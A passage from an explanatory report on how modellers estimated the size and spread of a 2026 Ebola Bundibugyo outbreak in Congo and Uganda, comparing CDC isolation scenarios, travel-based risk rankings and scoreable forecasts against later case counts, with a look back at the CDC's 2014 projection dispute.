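Here a and b describe the delay from first symptoms to death, which averaged 11.4 days in the 2012 outbreak. If a third of patients die, 131 deaths correspond to about 400 cases. But in a growing outbreak, many patients fell ill too recently to have died. If cases double every 14 days, the term in brackets raises the estimate by a factor of 1.7, to 678. McCabe and colleagues had no dates for individual cases or deaths, so they could not estimate the growth rate and tried several values. Doubling every 7 days gives 1,092 cases, and doubling every 21 days gives 575.

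They concluded that there had been about 400 to 900 cases, and were more confident because the two methods agreed. That agreement is weak evidence, because the 95% interval of the travel estimate ran from 39 to 870. Epistorm's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus* (2026) used the same two patients, but with airline and commuting data instead of border counts. Its median estimate was 773 infections, more than twice the estimate from border counts.

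The formula also depends on why people travel. In *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic*, Kim, Mills and Donnelly adapted it because most trips between Congo and Uganda are short. Someone who crosses for a day at the market will probably fall ill at home, so each case found in Uganda represents more cases in Congo than the formula assumes. Travel for medical care has the opposite effect, because it makes sick people more likely to cross the border than healthy ones. The first two patients had both travelled for care.

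*BVDOutbreakSize* (2026), from a third group, epiforecasts, combines these sources of evidence. It fits a renewal equation, with an R that changes over time, to suspected and confirmed cases and deaths in Congo and to exported cases and deaths in Uganda. It also estimates the share of cases each surveillance system detects. A language model drafted the code and analysis, and the researchers reviewed and revised them.

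*Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), a review by the European Union's disease agency, ECDC, reports that epiforecasts estimated on 13 June that there had been 2,321 to 8,011 infections, with an R0 of 1.29 to 3.06 (both 90% intervals). Four days earlier, BlueDot's *Estimating true size of the Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) estimated a total of 1,345 cases (735 to 2,255) from exported cases and population movement alone. The estimates differ partly because epiforecasts' figure includes people who are infected but not yet ill. At a growth rate of 0.05 a day and an incubation period of 8.5 days, there are about one and a half times as many infections as cases with symptoms.

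The two groups' multiples for under-reporting also look very different because they use different case counts as the baseline. The epiforecasts range is 3 to 10 times the number of confirmed cases. Epistorm's median for 22 May was 1.16 times the number of suspected cases and ten times the number of confirmed cases.

Later case counts do not show which estimate was right. Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026) lists 1,549 confirmed cases in the three affected countries by 4 July. Nearly everyone infected by 13 June would have fallen ill by then. Either the estimate of at least 2,321 infections by 13 June was too high, or at least a third of those infected had still not tested positive by 4 July.

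None of these groups had to know how much burials contributed to transmission, which matters more for projections of what an intervention would achieve.

### The CDC's scenarios

On 5 June, Mooring and colleagues published projections of how the outbreak might develop by 22 August. They used a branching process, a model that simulates who infects whom, starting from a single person. The method has four steps:

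1. Draw a random number of infections for each infected person, allowing for superspreading.
2. Draw the time of each infection. The average generation interval was between about 13 and 17 days.
3. Keep only simulated outbreaks that reached an assumed number of deaths by 24 May and had their first death by 24 April. Continue until there are 500 of them.
4. From 24 May, isolate 20%, 50%, 70% or 95% of patients, on average two days after their first symptoms, and run each outbreak on to 22 August. Isolated patients infect nobody.

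The number of deaths by 24 May was uncertain because Congo had reported 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths. Mooring and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure for 50, 100 and 200 deaths. The table gives their main results, which assume 50 deaths. The second column is their median R0 of 2.51 multiplied by the share of patients who are not isolated, and it ignores infections during the two-day delay.

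| Patients isolated | Approximate R | Simulations with at least 20,000 cases | Simulations with at least 4,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 0.8 | 1% | 3% |

With 95% isolation, every simulation stayed below 10,000 cases.

The results differ so much because three months is long enough for about six generations of infections. If R is 2.0, each generation is twice as large as the last, so the sixth is 64 times as large as the one at the start. If R is 1.25, the sixth is less than four times as large.

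The 65% figure became the headline, but the analysis also included a worse result. If there had already been 100 deaths, 76% of simulations with 20% isolation reached 20,000 cases. The effect of isolation also depended on the assumed number of deaths. With 70% isolation, 6% of simulations reached 10,000 cases if there had been 50 deaths, compared with 42% if there had been 200.

The most important assumption was the value of R0. *Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak* (2026), the supplement to the analysis, bases this value on published estimates for earlier Ebola outbreaks. Fitting the model hardly changed it, because a fast outbreak that began in late February and a slower one that began in January can both reach 50 deaths by 24 May. Mooring and colleagues state that their analysis provided no evidence of an unusually large R0, and that a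 better estimate would require good data on cases and deaths over time.

ECDC considered the value of 2.51 relatively high. An analysis of the 2012 Bundibugyo outbreak had estimated an R0 of 1.37, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 2.02. With that R0 and 20% isolation, R would be 1.1 and the sixth generation would be less than twice as large as the first, so 20,000 cases would be very unlikely. But 2.51 was not implausible, since it is well within the range that epiforecasts estimated from the 2026 outbreak.

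In the model, people who die can still infect others, but burials have no separate transmission rate. The model also assumes that isolated patients who die are buried safely. It therefore cannot show how burial teams would affect transmission from patients who are never isolated.

### What happened by 22 August

Congo had confirmed 5,514 cases and 2,642 deaths by the end date of the projections. In the scenario with 20% isolation, 85% of simulations had at least 10,000 cases, so the confirmed count was well below most of them.

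The gap is smaller than it looks, because the simulated totals include every case and laboratories confirm only some. In the model, about a third of patients die, but 48% of confirmed patients had died. If a third is correct, 2,642 deaths would correspond to about 8,000 cases. Allowing for patients who had not yet died, as McCabe and colleagues did, raises this to nearly 10,000. The total would be higher if some deaths also went unconfirmed, and lower if the virus killed more than a third of patients in this outbreak.

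Deaths are easier to compare. Fewer than 4,000 were confirmed, while 69% of simulations with 20% isolation and 22% of those with 50% isolation reached that number. The outcome therefore looks more like the 50% scenario, but this does not mean that half of patients were isolated. On the day of publication, the manager of the CDC's Ebola response said that isolation appeared to be at the lower end of the modelled range, according to ABC News' *Ebola outbreak could exceed 20,000 cases in 3 months* (2026). ESCMID, a European society of infectious disease specialists, wrote in late August that many cases had arisen outside known chains of transmission, which makes early isolation difficult.

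The case counts fit several explanations. From 18 June to 22 July, confirmed cases in Congo and Uganda grew at a rate of about 0.03 per day, which implies an R of about 1.6 if the generation time is 15 days. An R0 of 2.5 with 37% of patients isolated would produce this growth, as would an R0 of 2.0 with 20% isolated. People may also have avoided contact with the sick, which Mooring and colleagues left out of the model. Testing the scenarios properly would require measuring what share of patients were isolated and how quickly.

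The scenario with 20% isolation assumed no other change, so it is not a failed forecast just because 20,000 cases did not occur. Some reporting made it easy to mistake for one. AP's *Ebola outbreak in Central Africa could reach 20,000 cases* (2026) described the scenarios as "spanning from 10,000 cases to more than 20,000", although nearly all simulations with 70% isolation, and all with 95%, stayed below 10,000.

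### The dispute over the 2014 projection

The CDC had been through a similar argument before. In September 2014, its modellers projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 without further interventions or changes in behaviour. They estimated that actual cases were 2.5 times the number reported, which raised the projection to 1.4 million. The whole West African epidemic, including Guinea, ended with just over 28,000 reported cases, or about 70,000 with the same correction, which is a twentieth of the 1.4 million projected.

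Critics objected that the CDC had extended exponential growth over several months, much further than the data could support, and that such a large error would make people distrust models. The CDC replied that the figure described what would happen without a stronger response and was never a forecast. In the same report, the CDC calculated that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment centres or other settings where they were unlikely to infect anyone. The modellers also wanted to show governments the effect of waiting, and estimated that each month's delay in reaching that share would roughly triple the number of daily cases at the peak.

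The projection's condition was not met, so the outcome does not refute the calculation. But it was unreasonable to expect people to behave the same way for months while Ebola spread around them. In Liberia, cases began to fall before most of the new treatment centres opened, so changes in behaviour probably contributed a good deal to the decline. The projection was useful as an argument for acting quickly, but a health ministry could not have used its figure of 1.4 million to plan bed numbers.

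The 2026 analysis was more cautious. It covered three months, reported the share of simulations that reached each outbreak size, and gave four levels of isolation equal prominence. It still left out voluntary changes in behaviour, and ECDC warned that the method might overestimate cases over longer periods.

### Predicting where the virus would spread

Travel data were more directly useful for deciding where to look for new cases. Flowminder's *Population movements from Bunia, Mongbwalu and Rwampara* (2026) used mobile-phone records from 24 April to 23 May to rank Congo's health zones by the number of people arriving from the three zones at the centre of the outbreak. Flowminder reported in an update that eight of the top ten had confirmed cases by 1 June.

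Some of those zones already had cases when Flowminder published the ranking on 28 May, so only the others can be used to test its predictions. Flowminder also did not compare the ranking with one based on distance alone. In West Africa, distance alone had predicted much of Ebola's spread, and estimates from phone records had done poorly. Flowminder left out 63 of Congo's 519 health zones because of poor data, and it cautions that travel is only one factor in where the disease spreads.

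Rankings of countries by their risk of importing a case had mixed results. On 26 May, Epistorm assigned 23.5% of the risk of the next exported case to Rwanda, 15.5% to Tanzania and 14.8% to Kenya. By November, Global.health listed cases in Uganda, France, Kenya and Nigeria, but none in Rwanda or Tanzania. Three newly affected countries are too few to judge a ranking of 197 destinations, and border controls and the area of the outbreak had changed since May. Epistorm's model also left out the journeys of health workers, who are more exposed to the virus than most travellers.

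EPIcx Lab used air-travel data to rank European countries by their risk of importing a case, under several assumptions about where the outbreak would spread. France was in the top five under every assumption, and it detected an imported case on 24 June. This agrees with the ranking, but anyone who knew which European countries have the most flights to and from Africa would probably have named France too.

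### Forecasts that can be scored

Few of the published projections were forecasts for the next few weeks. ECDC made one on 17 June, when it described the chance of an imported case in the European Union or its close neighbours within two weeks as remote. France detected its case seven days later. A single case does not prove the estimate wrong, but ECDC had assumed past travel patterns would continue and, like Epistorm, had left out health workers.

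Epiforecasts published one-week forecasts of each data series and archived the successive versions, which makes them the best material for scoring. Anyone can compare them with later counts using coverage and the weighted interval score. The project's own summary does not include these scores.

*How many deaths will be attributed to the 2026 Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, asked how many deaths Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, would report in Ituri by 31 May. The combined forecast of 34 participants was 187, and the answer was 301. Congo had confirmed only 62 deaths by 2 June, so the answer must include suspected deaths. Forecasters therefore had to predict how officials would classify deaths as well as how many people would die.

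Metaculus forecasters also predicted 1,442 confirmed cases by 1 September. Congo passed that number in early July and had nearly four times as many by 22 August. About three months ahead, their forecast was far too low and the CDC's scenario with little isolation was probably too high.

Extrapolating the growth rate of mid-June would have overestimated later case counts by an increasing margin. On 18 June, Africa CDC counted 894 confirmed cases, almost 40% more than a week before, according to ABC News' *Ebola cases increase almost 40% in a week* (2026). At 40% growth a week, there would have been about 1,930 cases by 4 July, 25% more than the 1,549 that Global.health recorded. For cases confirmed after 18 June alone, the overestimate is 58%. By 22 August, there would have been about 20,000 cases, almost four times the confirmed total.
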